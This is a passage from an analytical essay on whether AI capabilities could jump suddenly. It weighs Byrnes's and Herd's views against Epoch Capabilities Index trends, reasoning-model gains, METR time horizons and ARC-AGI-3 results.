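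Byrnes's own breakdown of a later improvement supports this argument less than it first appears to. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training the similarly capable nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a 600-fold reduction. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. Even if researchers found the main algorithm quickly, the other improvements took years. Byrnes answers that a brain-like method would not depend on human data and would need so little computing power that researchers could test changes much faster. The transformer had neither advantage, and companies got most of its benefit only as they paid for larger training runs.

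### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch uses a statistical model to jointly estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's ability. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, so only the distance between two scores has meaning, as Globaia points out.

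| Model | Released | Trained to reason at length | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |

The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, scored about 6 and 7 points above the previous leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since then the best score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Epoch later scored GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167, which continues the rise without an obvious break.

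However, reasoning may not explain all of the acceleration. Another analysis by Epoch AI found that progress sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-mini. Ordinary models were already improving quickly that year, with the best score rising from 126.5 in February to 134.3 in October, or about 12 points a year. These scores have wide margins of error, so the exact date of the change is uncertain, but it would be wrong to attribute all of the acceleration to one invention.

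The index also would not reveal a small jump. Its 90% ranges for recent leaders extend about 3 points on either side, or two to three months of progress at the current rate. A component that produced several years' worth of general improvement would stand out clearly, but the index might not show the effect of one that transformed only a few kinds of work.

### Reasoning as a test case

Herd named the ability to stop and think as something language models lacked. Developers then used reinforcement learning and longer answers to get models to reason, without adding a module or copying the prefrontal cortex. This is the best example so far of leading models gaining a missing function.

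Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score, using a fitted curve that relates pretraining to benchmark performance. To match o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, an ordinary model would have needed about nine times more pretraining than GPT-4o had received. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about a tenfold increase, and individual estimates ranged from no extra pretraining to a hundredfold increase.

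Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computing power used to train the original model. If computing power for training grows fourfold a year, a tenfold gain equals more than a year and a half of growth. That fits the definition of a sharp change, a large gain from a small addition. But the models also used far more computing power when they answered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking switched on, and Epoch attributed roughly half of its gain to the training and half to the extra thinking.

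Pairs of similar models give another estimate. Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B on the same day in July 2025. The ordinary version scored 139.0 on the ECI and the reasoning version scored 144.8, a difference equal to nearly a year of progress at the pace of ordinary models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.6 points more than DeepSeek-V3, which was released less than a month earlier. That comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model.

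Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the gain was sudden or gradual. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and a separate, steeper one for reasoning models. Some other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not determine the exact rate.

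| Measure | Effect when reasoning models arrived |
|---|---|
| ECI | A jump, then progress 2 to 3 times as fast |
| METR time horizons | A jump, then progress 2 to 3 times as fast |
| Mathematics index | A jump, then progress 2 to 3 times as fast |
| WeirdML, unusual machine-learning problems | No visible acceleration |
| GeoBench, locating photographs | Little or none |
| Creative writing benchmark | Little or none |

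The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and supply a reward. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so it could have missed a change.

This history partly supports Herd's view, because one new function raised scores on many tasks. But the jump equaled a year or two of progress at most, and much of the later benefit came from extending the method. If memory for experience had a similar effect, it would be extremely valuable but would not suddenly turn a language model into a superintelligence.

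### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the full record from 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

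Such growth needs no new component. Suppose that a model has the same small chance, e, of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. Its time horizon is then

horizon ≈ 0.69 / e minutes

If an AI system has a constant 1% chance of failing in each minute of a task, its time horizon, meaning the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is 69 minutes. If the chance is 0.1%, the horizon is about 11.5 hours. Better memory could lower the chance of failure, but so could ordinary gains in reliability, and a longer horizon alone does not show which of the two caused it.

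METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a new memory system raised the horizon from 20 hours to 500, those tasks could not measure the difference. They are also too short to show whether a system gets better at a job over several months.

### ARC-AGI-3 within one year

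Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, seem to show a much sharper change. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the Standard harness, ARC Prize's like-for-like measure. Leading models had already used reasoning for 18 months when the benchmark appeared, so reasoning alone had not been enough to score well.

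Steady progress can still produce this pattern. Epoch's mathematics index uses a formula that, with its scale set to one, becomes

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose each one-unit rise in ability multiplies the odds of success on a task by e, about 2.718. If ability starts 5.3 units below the task's difficulty, the chance of success is 0.5%. If ability then rises by one unit a month, the chance reaches about 60% in under six months. Converted to this scale, the best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by roughly one unit a month both from March to July and from July to September. This is only an illustration, since ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model plays, not just whether it wins.

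The ECI rose by about 11 points between February and September, which is somewhat faster than usual, though the difference is within the uncertainty of the scores. Models can therefore go from almost always failing a benchmark to often succeeding while their general ability improves at close to its normal pace. Models from two companies made large gains on ARC-AGI-3, which makes it less likely that one secret component was responsible. Developers could also practise on the public games, so part of the gains may be specific to this kind of puzzle.

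The rise passes the threshold test but does not show what changed inside the models. The experiment in which a harness preserved Astra's earlier thoughts is stronger evidence for a missing function, because the model stayed the same.

### How each side reads the trends

Herd can treat reasoning as one missing function and memory as the next. On his view, the index has continued smoothly because most benchmarks require little long-term memory. The harness result is consistent with this, at least within a single game.

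People who expect scaling to be enough can point to the nearly straight ECI trend since September 2024. Developers changed their training methods, tools and harnesses during those two years, yet no single change caused a lasting break in the trend. An essay by Epoch AI also described reasoning models as continuous with earlier innovations, though it was mainly about how companies divide computing power between building models and running them. But reasoning did produce a jump at the start of the straight line, and adding another missing function could do the same.

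Byrnes thinks the trends track the wrong kind of system. The index can't reflect a method that nobody has made work yet, so smooth progress by language models is compatible with his forecast of a sudden change. Past trends are therefore poor evidence against his forecast, and they don't support it either. Alexander's waiting-time argument avoids this problem by using the dates of past discoveries, but it predicts only when a discovery might come, not how much it would improve AI capabilities.

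Others expect a plateau. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used for reasoning training, then growing tenfold every few months, might catch up with total training computing power within about a year. Its growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress might slow too. The ECI had not visibly slowed by September 2026. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in late October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power used in training runs grows fourfold a year, those runs will take a larger share of the chips every year, which cannot continue indefinitely. Gundlach and colleagues add that slower growth in computing power would reduce the gains from designs that work best at large scale.

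Herd and Byrnes both think language models lack something important, so a plateau would not show which of them is right. It would be most useful to measure how well AI systems learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks, separately from their general ability. If their success rose along with the ECI while their memory systems stayed the same, that would support the case for scaling. If their success stayed near zero until developers added lasting memory to an existing model, and fell back when they removed that memory, that would support Herd's view. Byrnes expects such additions to fail, and expects a system with a different learning method to overtake the best language models using far less computing power.
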